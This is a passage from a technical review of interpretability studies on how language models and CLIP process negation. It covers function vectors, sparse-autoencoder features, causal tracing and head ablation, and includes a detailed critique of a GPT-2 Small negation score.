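| Copy the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 (take everything from the negation word on) |
| Bracket the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 (same rule) |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 (last word of the sentence) |
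| Label each token | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 (everything from the negation word on) |

Neither model beat the rule of always answering "not" on the detection task, but Qwen3-4B clearly beat the rule for copying the scope. It must therefore have succeeded on at least a fifth of the test sentences by getting right ones where the rule fails, as the rule would on the sentence about the mayor. But it gave the last word of the scope correctly in only a third of sentences, so its success depends heavily on how it has to answer.

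To look inside the models, Yanaka and Yamamoto used function vectors, an existing method for condensing a task into a single vector. The steps were as follows:

1. They recorded each attention head's output at the last token of prompts with worked examples, and averaged it over many prompts for the same task.
2. They gave the model prompts without examples, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
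3. They kept the ten heads with the largest effect and added up their average outputs to form the function vector.
4. They added this vector to the residual stream in one layer, again without worked examples, and checked whether the model now performed the task. For answers of several tokens, they added it at each further token too.

The heads with large effects are in the middle and late layers of both models. For comparison, the researchers used task vectors, which replace the whole residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt with worked examples. They tested both kinds of vector only on sentences the model had answered correctly when given ten examples.

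The vectors restored accuracy in copying the negation word to about 90% in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For scope, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, and task vectors generally worked better than function vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may have trouble identifying a task when its answers are several tokens long, or that they may not learn scope from the examples. Answer length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because function vectors also had little effect on GPT-J-6B when the task required only the last word.

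These interventions give causal evidence about how a model follows an instruction to find a negation word, but less about how it processes negation. A vector that made "not" a likely output would do well on the detection task because "not" is often the right answer. The ten heads also may not be the ones that respond to "not" when a model completes "The capital of Spain is not".

### Sparse features that respond to negation

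Another approach looks for directions in the residual stream that stand for negation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, z is its activation, and b is a constant vector. Nearly all activations are zero for any given token. Researchers can see which words activate a feature, then add or remove the feature to test its effect.

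Tariq, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, used this method on GPT-2 Small and the much larger Gemma-2-27B. GPT-2 Small scored close to chance on artificial tasks that required it to extract logical information. The researchers conclude that it relies on which words occur, not on how they combine. Such a model could not distinguish the two sentences about the mayor, which contain the same words. Researchers using patching have reported heads in GPT-2 Small that respond to negation, and this result neither confirms nor rules them out.

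Tariq and colleagues tested Gemma-2-27B on sentences in which made-up words replaced real ones, so that the model could not answer from what it knew about the world. With real words, a model could rate "A robin is not a fish" as likely even if it mishandled "not". They found a small set of features in layer 10 that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and they could invert the model's logical state by intervening on these features. Ablating features in earlier layers weakened the later representations by about 40%, which suggests that the signal builds up over several layers.

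Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found that changing a single feature can add or remove negation when a model translates a sentence. They chose features that were more active at the negated word, such as "finish" in "We will not finish the chapter tonight", than at the same word in the affirmative sentence. They then added or subtracted a feature throughout the source sentence. The table gives the share of translations from English in which this reversed the meaning and preserved the rest of the content.

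| Model | Where the feature is active | Negation added (%) | Negation removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 4 | Negation words | 96.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10 | Negation words and tokens in negated contexts | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | Tokens in negated contexts | 83.8 | 91.0 |

The Gemma feature seems to detect the negation word itself. The Llama feature is closer to what a model would need to track scope, because it is active on the words around the negation. It could still respond to any word that follows "not", since the sentences used to select the features had only one clause. Nguyen and colleagues also tested longer, natural sentences, but they chose what the negation applied to by marking the tokens of the main clause and changing only those. Zhou and colleagues can also tell "Y" from "not Y" at the last token of the negated concept from early layers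 on, so information about "not" has reached that token.

### Attaching "not" to the right event

To separate detection from scope, an experimenter has to keep "not" in the prompt and vary what it applies to. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. Their longer prompts give three assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model must label the claim true, false or unknown. Only one assumption describes the same event as the claim, and the other two are distractors.

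Adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption changed the logit difference between "true" and "false" by 14.29 on average in Qwen3-8B, while the same change to a distractor moved it by only 0.39. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 10.19 and 0.66. A model that merely detected "not" somewhere in the prompt would respond about equally to both changes. Only three of the seven models the researchers tried passed all their behavioural tests.

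Doan and colleagues propose that the models compute something equivalent to

r = m₁p₁p + m₂p₂p + m₃p₃p

Here m is 1 if an assumption matches the claim's event and 0 otherwise. The polarity of each assumption (p₁, p₂ and p₃) and of the claim (p) is +1 if affirmative and −1 if negated. The answer is "true" if r is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "unknown" if it is 0. For John and PlaceA, the matching assumption contributes 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the claim is false. Negated distractors contribute nothing because their m is 0.

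The researchers used distributed alignment search to find these quantities inside the models. The method learns which part of a vector, here a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, to swap between two prompts so that the answer changes as the formula predicts. At the last token of the claim in Qwen3-8B, swapping the claim's polarity in layer 14 gave the predicted answer in 88.1% of cases, even in the control condition with the lowest success rate. The corresponding figures were 90.7% for event matching in layer 16 and 99.9% for whether the two polarities agree in layer 18. By the answer position, the figure for the claim's polarity had fallen to 13.3%, while the figure for agreement was still 99.3%. The model seems to compare the polarities at the claim and then pass on mainly the result.

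A search this flexible can find structure that the model does not use. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that the search could partly control even an untrained network if the network was large enough. Doan and colleagues therefore scrambled the subspaces they had found, which lowered accuracy by 35 to 64 percentage points more than scrambling random subspaces of the same size.

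They also changed two quantities at once. Starting from prompts where no event matched and the answer was "unknown", they inserted a "match" from one prompt and a polarity comparison from another. Qwen3-8B then gave the predicted "true" or "false" in 98.5% and 92.3% of cases. Inserting only one of the two worked in at most 2.8%. The polarity subspace may still hold something closer to a true-or-false verdict than a comparison of polarities. When they took a value from a prompt without a match and inserted it into a prompt with one, the answer stayed the same in at most 13.5% of the cases where it should have.

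The matching step helps answer the wider question of whether models keep the affirmative content under negation. The model has to match "John did not visit PlaceA" to "John visited PlaceA", so it must keep the event recognisable and treat its polarity separately. But the model reads this event from the prompt, whereas it has to recall "Madrid" from its weights.

The test of scope is also limited because each event has its own sentence, so full stops separate the negated event from the others. In "The man who did not call is the mayor", the model has to use the grammar to find the boundary. A matching experiment would swap internal states between that sentence and "The man who did call is not the mayor", and test whether the model's answers about the call and the mayor change independently.

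## CLIP's text encoder: tracing "no" to the end of the caption

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption matches an image. An image encoder turns the image into a vector, a separate text encoder does the same for the caption, and the score is the scaled dot product of the two vectors. The text encoder is a 12-layer transformer with left-to-right attention, and its output comes from the last token, which marks the end of the text. In "There are no giraffes.", the word "no" can affect the score only if attention carries its signal to that last token, either directly or through the tokens in between. Researchers tracing the signal therefore know where it starts and where it must end.

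### Captions, foils and the causal tracing effect

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, traced this signal with activation patching. Their sentences come from *VALSE* (2021), a benchmark that pairs each image with a correct caption and an incorrect one, called a foil. Its existence test is built from counting questions about photographs. If the answer to "How many animals are shown?" is 0, the caption is "There are no animals shown" and the foil leaves out "no". About half of the pairs have the negation in the caption and the rest have it in the foil, so a model can't pass by always rejecting sentences that contain "no".

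Swapping vectors position by position requires sentences of equal length, so Quantmeyer and colleagues added "some" to affirmative plural sentences, as in "There are some giraffes." They also dropped 15 examples with unusual wording, which left 490. CLIP scored the caption higher than the foil in 68.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The caption scored more than one point higher in 153 cases and at least one point lower in 42, and the scores were closer in the other 295. The researchers traced the signal in the 153 clear successes.

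For each pair, they patched one vector at a time from the negated sentence into the plain one, at every position and layer, and scored the result against the image. Suppose that a photograph of giraffes scores 25 with "There are some giraffes." and 22 with "There are no giraffes." If one swapped vector lowers the plain sentence's score to 23, its causal tracing effect is

CTE = (S plain − S patched) / (S plain − S negated) = (25 − 23) / (25 − 22) = 2/3

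Unlike the gap shift, the causal tracing effect measures how much of negation's effect a single vector can produce in a sentence without negation.

### The route through the layers

The table shows the average effect at four positions. Layer 0 means the token vectors before the first layer, and "noun" means the first token of the word after "no", such as "giraffes".

| Negation in | Position | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
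|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | "no" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Foil | Noun | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Foil | Full stop | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Foil | Last token | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Caption | "no" | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Caption | Noun | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Caption | Full stop | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
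| Caption | Last token | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The values in layers 0 and 12 follow from the design, and only the layers in between contain findings. The two sentences differ only in "no" and "some", so swapping that token's vector at the start reproduces the whole negated run. After layer 12, only the last token's vector affects the output.

When the negation is in the foil, most of the effect stays at "no" through layer 3, after which the effect there drops sharply. The heads in layer 4 read the output of layer 3, so a swap just before them changes what they read, but a swap just after them is mostly too late. Most of the signal therefore leaves "no" in layer 4. Much of it goes to the full stop, and from layer 8 on, the last token has the largest effect. Yoon and colleagues traced a similar route in the language model Gemma 3.

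The noun has a much larger effect when the negation is in the caption (0.60 in layer 4, instead of 0.17). Quantmeyer and colleagues suggest that CLIP may need more information about the noun to establish that the object appears nowhere in the image, but they call this explanation speculative. The text encoder never receives the image, so it processes "There are no giraffes." identically whether or not giraffes are present. The image only determines which changes in the caption's vector affect the score. The difference must therefore come from the images, or from the sentences, which differ between the two halves of the dataset. For instance, every caption in one negated group reads "There are no people."

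On the construction account, the model combines the negation with the word it negates, so an early effect should appear at the noun. The caption half of the data fits this prediction much better than the foil half. In both halves, the middle layers spread the signal over several positions. Quantmeyer and colleagues swapped only one vector at a time, so they could not test how these positions work together.

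### The heads that attend to "no"

To find the heads that move the signal, Quantmeyer and colleagues compared how much attention each head pays to "no" with how much it pays to "some" in the matching plain sentence. They took the largest difference over all the positions that the head reads from, and averaged it over the dataset. Only about 8% of the 96 heads had an average above 0.1, most of them in early layers. Three stood out:

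| Head | Negation in foil | Negation in caption |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 2 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Layer 4, head 3 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Layer 3, head 6 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Head 2 in layer 4 attends to "no" mainly from the full stop. This matches the tracing results, in which the signal leaves "no" in layer 4 and much of it arrives at the full stop. As a check, Quantmeyer and colleagues repeated the attention analysis on 554 sentences from another dataset, including a sentence about organisations that recommend "no alcohol during pregnancy". Attention to "no" was again highest in the early layers. Head 2 in layer 4 scored highly, but head 1 in layer 2 scored higher.

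These heads are only candidates for parts of the mechanism, because the researchers did not patch or ablate any of them. The heads attend to "no" just as much when CLIP chooses the wrong caption, and no head above 0.1 had an attention score that correlated noticeably with the caption's lead over the foil. CLIP's errors must therefore come from something other than a failure to attend to the word.

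### What a similarity score can show

Part of the problem is that the signal only weakly affects the final comparison. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token's vector to distinguish captions from their negated versions. In three sizes of CLIP, the probes were at least 99% accurate at layer 4. In Quantmeyer and colleagues' experiment, swapping the last token's vector at that layer produced less than a fifth of negation's effect on the score.

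For search queries containing a negation, Sammani and colleagues then shifted the last token's vector along the probe's direction in every layer. A multimodal language model judged the top image for each query, and the share showing the right scene without the negated object rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. This suggests that CLIP encodes negation more clearly than its similarity scores reflect.

The noun in a caption can easily outweigh "no". *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that CLIP chose the right caption out of four 69.1% of the time when that caption was affirmative, but only 6.8% of the time when it contained only a negated statement. Guessing would give 25%. For one image, CLIP chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" over the correct "A car is not included in this image". The word "no" may well have lowered the first caption's score,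 but not enough to cancel the match between "tennis racket" and the image. The VALSE pairs avoid this problem because the caption and foil contain the same noun. Like sensitivity for language models, they test whether "no" moves the score in the right direction, not whether it moves the score far enough for the correct caption to beat the others.

A model can also get negated captions right for the wrong reason. In *Omni-NegCLIP*, Xu (2026) tested CoN-CLIP, an existing version of CLIP fine-tuned to move images away from false negated captions. It scored 99.7% on CC-Neg, where the negated caption is always false. On NegRefCOCOg, where a model must find the image that fits a negated caption, it scored only 55.2%, below ordinary CLIP's 57.7%. Sammani and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP gives negated queries lower scores than any query without negation, whatever they negate, and lowering the score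 of every caption with "no" is enough to pass CC-Neg.

Errors are also ambiguous, since they may come from the image network. Quantmeyer and colleagues found that CLIP did better on VALSE when the object took up more of the image. Excluding images in which the object covered less than a tenth of the area raised accuracy to 85%. A model that fails to detect a small giraffe will misjudge "There are no giraffes." even if it processes "no" correctly.

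Any score of this kind may also be limited in what it can express. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that no space of CLIP-like vectors can represent both basic image content and negation correctly. The proof uses strict conditions for negation. For example, a text must be less similar to its negation than any other text is. Choosing between a VALSE caption and its foil requires much less, so the proof does not rule out good results on that test.

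The most important limitation for accounts of negation is that a similarity score doesn't show what the encoder has put in place of the negated concept. If a photograph of giraffes scores lower, the encoder may have suppressed "giraffes" or constructed something like "an empty savannah". Researchers can't use the ordinary logit lens to tell which, because CLIP's text encoder doesn't predict words. CLIP also doesn't have to recall an answer such as "Madrid", so how it processes "no" isn't direct evidence of whether a language model recalls the affirmative answer when the prompt is negated.

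### Zeroing heads in chest X-ray models

Radiology reports often state what an X-ray does not show, so two later studies examine the internals of CLIP-style models. In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) examined CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford, and two versions, CON1 and CON2, whose text encoders they fine-tuned on 230 images. CON1 learned to match each image with its own description. CON2 also trained on an image and a description of the opposite condition, using a method adapted from CoN-CLIP. Retrieval accuracy on negated prompts rose by about 10% in CON1 and nearly 15% in CON2.

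Vu and Sheshappanavar zeroed each of the 96 heads in each text encoder, one at a time, and measured how much this lowered the similarity between the prompt "No evidence of pleural effusion." (fluid around the lungs) and one X-ray. In CheXagent, only a few scattered heads had much effect. More heads had a large effect in CON1, including several whose removal raised the similarity. In CON2, the heads that supported the match were mainly in the middle and late layers. Vu and Sheshappanavar conclude that training with opposites made negation processing deeper and more consistent.

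However, the maps do not isolate negation. Removing a head that carries "pleural effusion" to the last token would lower the similarity even if the head ignored "no". The researchers could have separated the two effects by removing the same heads on "Evidence of pleural effusion." and comparing the changes, but they used only one prompt and one image for each model. Setting a head to zero can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to negation. The late heads in CON2 therefore do not contradict the early ones that Quantmeyer and colleagues found, because late layers have to pass the whole caption's meaning to the last token.

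### Using causal tracing to decide where to train

Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, used tracing to choose which layers of CLIP to train most. Their method, negation-aware selective training, has three steps:

1. They computed the causal tracing effect on 5,013 pairs such as "There is severe edema." and "There is no edema." The heatmap was similar to the earlier one, with a strong effect in layers 0 to 3, a sharp drop at layer 4 and a gradual rise at the last token.
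2. They averaged the effects within each layer and rescaled them into weights α, so that the layer with the largest effect received 1 and the layer with the smallest received 0.
3. They froze CLIP's original weights and trained small added matrices in the text encoder, multiplying the gradient in each layer by α^β, with β = 0.5. A larger β concentrates the training on fewer layers.

The training data contained nearly a million pairs of X-rays and texts, with false statements that changed a condition's presence, location or severity. The table compares the resulting model with ordinary CLIP, CLIP after standard fine-tuning, and NegBench, an earlier version of CLIP trained on negated captions of everyday images. Recall@1 is how often the top-ranked caption was right. Claim accuracy is how often the model picked the true statement from a set of usually five to seven. The last column shows how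 many percentage points better a model did on affirmative wording, such as "aerated alveoli", than on negated wording with the same meaning, such as "no pneumonia".

| Model | Recall@1 (%) | Claim accuracy (%) | Affirmative advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.5 | 24.6 | 15.4 |
| CLIP, standard fine-tuning | 34.6 | 38.9 | 9.8 |
| NegBench | 43.1 | 48.7 | 6.3 |
| NAST | 49.5 | 55.6 | 2.8 |

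Only a small part of this gain seems to come from the tracing. The standard fine-tuning left out the sets of competing statements, so it differs from NAST in more than its layer weights. When Abbasi and colleagues trained NegBench and NAST on the same medical data, NAST's recall was only 2.5 points higher. NAST's recall was still 47.8% when they set β to 0.1, which makes the layer weights nearly equal. At that setting, a layer with α = 0.1 keeps 79% of its gradient, compared with 32% at β = 0.5.

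Training the early layers does seem to help. Xu fine-tuned the 12 layers of CLIP's text encoder one at a time, without using causal tracing, and training the early layers improved the handling of negation more than training the late ones. Training the first six together gave 64.5% on NegRefCOCOg, slightly above the 63.2% for training all twelve. But training a layer can help even if the original model doesn't process negation there, and Quantmeyer and colleagues cite similar findings from work on editing facts. A direct test of the tracing would repeat NAST with the same data and objectives, but with the layers weighted equally or the weights shuffled between them. Abbasi and colleagues report neither comparison.

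## GPT-2 Small: mid-layer heads and a disputed score

GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, so researchers can patch each one separately and look for those that respond to negation. Al Mofael and colleagues (2026) did this and concluded that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 are responsible for negation in this model. Those heads come well before the copy-suppression heads, which are in layers 10 and 11. However, the conclusion depends on a score that probably should be interpreted in the opposite way.

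### The Negation Effect Score

Al Mofael and colleagues built 12,000 pairs of matched affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates. The templates cover subjects such as capitals, abilities, jobs and colours, and the negation words include "not", "never", "cannot" and "doesn't". The model reads the beginning of each sentence, called the prefix, and the researchers look at its prediction for the next word. For each pair they calculate a Negation Effect Score (NES):

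NES = log P(target | affirmative prefix) − log P(target | negated prefix)

They count a pair as a failure if the score is above 0, which they take to mean that the model's bias towards the fact has overridden the negation word. The table shows six of the eight templates. The last column converts the mean score into a ratio of probabilities, assuming the target is the same word after both prefixes.

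| Template | Mean score | Median score | Counted as failures (%) | Target's probability after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital_of | 2.04 | 1.93 | 100.0 | 7.7 times lower |
| likes | 3.76 | 3.75 | 100.0 | 43 times lower |
| in_container | 1.88 | 0.12 | 55.0 | 6.6 times lower |
| can_ability | 0.96 | 0.33 | 60.3 | 2.6 times lower |
| has_object | 0.08 | 0.01 | 50.8 | 1.1 times lower |
| drives_vehicle | −2.26 | −3.19 | 24.6 | 9.6 times higher |

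By this count, GPT-2 Small fails on every sentence about capitals and does best on sentences about vehicles.

### What a positive score means

Whether a positive score is a failure depends on the target. In a matched pair such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is not Paris", the affirmative answer, "Paris", follows both prefixes. The researchers' explanation of positive scores fits "Paris" as the target, because a bias towards the fact would favour that word.

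Suppose that GPT-2 gives "Paris" a probability of 40% after "The capital of France is" and 5.2% after "The capital of France is not". The score is then

ln(0.40 / 0.052) = 2.04

which is the mean for the capital template. The word "not" has made "Paris" almost eight times less probable, and that is the right direction. A model that ignored "not" would score 0, and a model that found "Paris" more probable after "not" would score below 0.

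If the target is the affirmative answer, the success and failure labels must be swapped. The 100% failure rate for capitals then means that negation lowered the probability of the affirmative answer in every pair. The vehicle template becomes the worst of the eight, because negation usually made the target more probable there. This may be because people often write that someone "does not drive a car", whereas "drives a" is more likely to introduce a particular make. In the ability template, the real failures would be the roughly 40% of pairs that the researchers counted as successes. This corrected reading agrees with the sensitivity measure that Zhou and colleagues use.

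Al Mofael and colleagues also describe a failure as the "negated continuation" having a lower log-probability than its affirmative counterpart. This could mean that each prefix has its own target, such as "Paris" for the affirmative prefix and "Lyon" for the negated one. A positive score would still not show a failure, because a model that processed "not" perfectly would divide its probability among many cities. It could easily give "Lyon" less probability after the negated prefix than it gives "Paris" after the affirmative one.

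The original labels would be right if the target were "Lyon" after both prefixes. A positive score would then mean that "not" had made an acceptable answer less probable. But the affirmative sentence would be "The capital of France is Lyon", and GPT-2 has no factual bias towards that.

Changing the labels does not make GPT-2 Small good at negation. "Paris" could still be the most probable city after "not", even at 5.2%. Its probability could also fall because "The capital of France is not" often continues with a word like "only" or "a", which leaves less probability for every city. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that any measure based on the log-probability of one answer has this weakness. The answer gap avoids this problem.

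The researchers call their criterion strict and say that GPT-2 may produce many reasonable continuations in pairs they count as failures. However, Tariq and colleagues found that the model performed close to chance on artificial logical tasks, so there is little reason to credit it with much logical ability.

### Patching the heads in layers 4 and 5

To find where negation takes effect, Al Mofael and colleagues inserted activations from the affirmative run into the negated run, at the last token of the prefix. The effect on the score was largest in layers 4 and 5 and became smaller or mixed in later layers. When they patched heads one at a time, inserting the affirmative outputs of L5H11 and L4H4 raised the score most clearly. They interpret this rise as a drift towards the affirmative meaning.

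The formula for the score, however, implies that a head that carries the effect of "not" should move the score down from 2.04 towards 0 when it receives its affirmative output. The patch changes only the negated run, so it affects only the second term. If the researchers replaced every activation, GPT-2 would give "Paris" its original 40% again and the score would fall to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patched run typically produces an output between those of the two original runs.

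A rise from 2.04 to 2.3, for example, would mean that "Paris" had fallen from 5.2% to 4.0%, so the patch would have pushed the negated run further from the affirmative one. A rise moves the score towards the affirmative run only in pairs that start below 0, as most of the vehicle sentences do. Separate results for each template would show how much those pairs contribute.

One explanation is that L5H11 and L4H4 support the affirmative answer more in the negated run than they would without the "not". They would then counteract the negation, and replacing their outputs would let the rest of the model lower "Paris" further.

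Moving a head's output from one word to a different one may also affect the prediction. In the capital example, the affirmative prefix ends in "is" and the negated one in "not". A head's output at "is" may contain information about that word, such as which words tend to follow it, so inserting that output at "not" can change the prediction even if the head has no particular role in negation. Yoon and colleagues reduce this problem with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where the affirmative and negated versions end in the same token.

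### Ablation and "rescue"

Al Mofael and colleagues next disabled the highest-ranked heads in groups of increasing size. The mean score rose, which they took as a sign that GPT-2 had become less sensitive to negation. They also tested five negation forms ("can't", "cannot", "does not", "doesn't" and "never") on held-out ability sentences, and disabling heads raised the score for all five.

If the target is the affirmative answer and the ablation affects only the negated run, a higher score means that the target became less probable after the negation word, which is an improvement. This fits an explanation the researchers give when discussing a later result. They suggest that the heads encode a strong prior for factual, affirmative statements, so removing them weakens that bias and can help the model handle the negation word correctly. This plausibly explains why "Paris" might become less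 probable, but it contradicts their description of the higher score as weaker sensitivity to negation.

Ablating a head could also make the model less likely to predict "Paris" for reasons unrelated to negation. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablating a component disturbs everything it contributes to the task. If a head carries information about the subject, ablating it would make "Paris" less likely with or without the "not".

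Most heads in GPT-2 Small seem to have several functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to inspect all 144 heads and found only 14 whose ten most prominent features were all closely related. It estimates that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks.

As a control, Al Mofael and colleagues ablated randomly chosen heads, which produced flat or noisy changes in the score. This shows that disabling just any group of heads does not have the same effect. The control does not show that the chosen heads are specific to negation, because heads that help predict the target in any sentence would also stand out from random ones. A stricter control would be to disable the same heads on the affirmative prefix and measure the target's log-probability.

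After the ablation, the researchers performed a step they call "rescue", in which they replaced the disabled heads' outputs with those from the affirmative run. This raised the score even further than ablation had. The name "rescue" suggests restoring the heads' original outputs from the negated run, but that would return the model and its score exactly to their starting point.

Al Mofael and colleagues acknowledge that this does not restore the baseline. They treat the further rise in the score as evidence that the heads are sufficient to restore an affirmative bias. But if the heads' affirmative outputs restored support for "Paris", its probability after "not" should rise and the score should fall. The suggested prior for affirmative statements can explain the effect of ablation, but it does not easily explain the effect of rescue.

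The rescue is not an independent test either. The researchers chose L5H11 and L4H4 because inserting their affirmative outputs raised the score. The rescue again inserts affirmative outputs into the highest-ranked heads, so another rise is close to what one would expect from that selection.

To test whether these heads can produce the effect of "not" by themselves, an experimenter would have to put their outputs from the negated run into the affirmative run. If the heads can do this, "Paris" should become less probable. An increase in its probability would instead support the idea that the heads work against negation.

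Several findings do not depend on the labels. Negation words change GPT-2's predictions consistently in some templates and hardly at all on average in others. Intervening on a small group of heads, mainly in layers 4 and 5, changes the score more than intervening on random heads does, and ablation changes it in the same direction for five forms of negation. The figures do not support the claims that GPT-2 fails on every capital, that ablation weakens its sensitivity to negation, or that these heads form a minimal circuit for negation.

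### The outside test on xNot360

Al Mofael and colleagues also tried their heads on xNot360, a set of sentence pairs that other researchers had published. With eight heads selected, the mean scores were:

| Condition | Mean score | Target's probability after negation |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.762 | 2.14 times lower |
| Ablation | 0.755 | 2.13 times lower |
| "Rescue" | 0.764 | 2.15 times lower |

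Ablating the heads lowered the score here, whereas it had raised the score on the templates. The researchers suggest that the same heads may amplify nearby negation words such as "not" and "never" in more varied, natural text. If so, removing the heads would slightly harm the model's handling of negation, and patching them would repair it. The researchers leave a full analysis of this reversal to future work.

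The researchers don't acknowledge that this explanation reverses the meaning of the score. On the templates, they treat a higher score as worse, but on xNot360 they treat the drop to 0.755 as harm and the rise to 0.764 as recovery. Only the second interpretation fits a target equal to the affirmative answer. Under the first, ablation would have improved GPT-2's handling of negation on xNot360 and "rescue" would have made it worse.

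The changes are also too small to support much of an explanation. Ablation reduced the score by 0.007, less than 1% of its original value, and the "rescue" left it 0.002 above where it started. Attributing such small changes to these eight heads would require knowing how much the score changes when other groups of eight heads are ablated on the same sentences. The circuit may behave differently in new text, but the result is equally consistent with these heads having little effect there.

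The dataset is a poor match for the experiment. Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023), in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs*, built xNot360 from sentence templates to test whether a model can tell if one sentence negates another. Only 180 of its 360 pairs are negations. One of the others is "Practicing mindfulness reduces stress" and "Not practicing mindfulness reduces stress". The second sentence is about people who do not practise mindfulness, so it does not negate the first. A model that accepts the first sentence has no logical reason to find "stress" less probable at the end of the second.

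Other pairs negate both halves of a conditional. For example, "If a person is granted parole, they can be released from prison early" is paired with "If a person is not granted parole, they cannot be released from prison early", which is also not its negation. If Al Mofael and colleagues averaged over all 360 pairs, half of the scores do not measure a response to true negation. GPT-2 also did no better than chance on the task the dataset was made for, since it labelled every pair a negation and was right exactly half the time.

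### Other evidence about the middle layers

A second patching study of the same model points to different layers. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used 8,000 pairs of sentences whose sentiment depends on context, including pairs that differ in a simple negation, such as "nice" and "not nice". Hatua swapped activations one layer at a time and measured the change with a probe that classifies sentiment as positive or negative from the model's final layer. Simple negation had its largest effect in layer 11, the last one. Hatua also tested other types of context, including sarcasm and double negation, and none had its largest effect in layers 4 to 7.

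The two results conflict less than they appear to. Across all context types, layers 4 to 7 accounted for 39% of the total effect, compared with 46% for layers 8 to 11. The probe also reads the final layer, so a swap in layer 11 changes the probe's input almost directly, while a swap in layer 4 has to pass through the rest of the model. Al Mofael and colleagues measured the probability of one word at one position. A model could use different layers to lower the probability of "Paris" and to judge that a film was "not nice".

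The manual inspection of all 144 heads doesn't confirm the role of L5H11 and L4H4 either, since neither appears in the resulting list of notable heads. Their absence is weak evidence against them, because the researchers looked at only ten features per head and would have missed a function that several heads share. The listed head most clearly linked to negation words is L2H0, whose features respond to short phrases after words such as "not", "never", "just" and "more". L2H0 would be a natural place to look for an earlier step that detects the negation word before the heads in layers 4 and 5 act.

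Al Mofael and colleagues looked mainly at attention heads and did not exhaustively trace the paths through MLP layers. MLP layers at the answer position could combine "not" with the information that attention brings there, and patching head outputs one by one would not show how.

The experiment can't determine whether GPT-2 Small first recalls "Paris" and then suppresses it, or extracts it less strongly from the start, because both would give a positive score.

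## Llama and Mistral: building "not Y" against late attention that favours the affirmative answer

The "not" in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" affects the output of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models. But in about half of such prompts, they still score the affirmative answer, here "frog", above a fitting alternative such as "dog". Zhou and colleagues explain these failures by two competing processes in each model. Attention in the middle layers brings a representation of "not an amphibian" to the answer position, while attention a few layers later still favours "frog". The experiments compare the scores of both answers, which avoids a weakness of the GPT-2 study, whose score seems to follow the probability of a single word.

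### Accuracy and sensitivity

The test set contains 648 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is". Zhou and colleagues call the negated concept Y, so Y is "amphibian" here. They wrote 81 pairs of questions and answers by hand, doubled the number with GPT-4's help, and put every pair into four templates. In negated form, the other three templates are "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians", "Something that is an animal and not an amphibian is" and "What is an animal that is not an amphibian? It is". The topics include festivals, careers, planets and operating systems.

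They tested six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. Here, positive accuracy is how often a model prefers "frog" on the affirmative prompt, negative accuracy is how often it prefers "dog" on the negated prompt, and sensitivity is how often "not" moves the answer gap towards "dog".

Negative accuracy was 45% to 58% and sensitivity was 95% to 98%, where guessing would give about 50% on both. Adding "not" therefore almost always shifts the models in the right direction, but in about half of the prompts the shift is too small to produce the correct answer.

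A single pair of answers could be unrepresentative, since a model might like "dog" for reasons unrelated to amphibians. The researchers therefore generated more answers of each kind and compared the average scores of the two groups. The results changed little:

| Model | Sensitivity (%) | Negative accuracy (%) | Positive accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 97.8 | 64.2 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 88.7 |
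| OLMo 2 | 98.9 | 60.8 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 98.5 | 55.7 | 96.6 |
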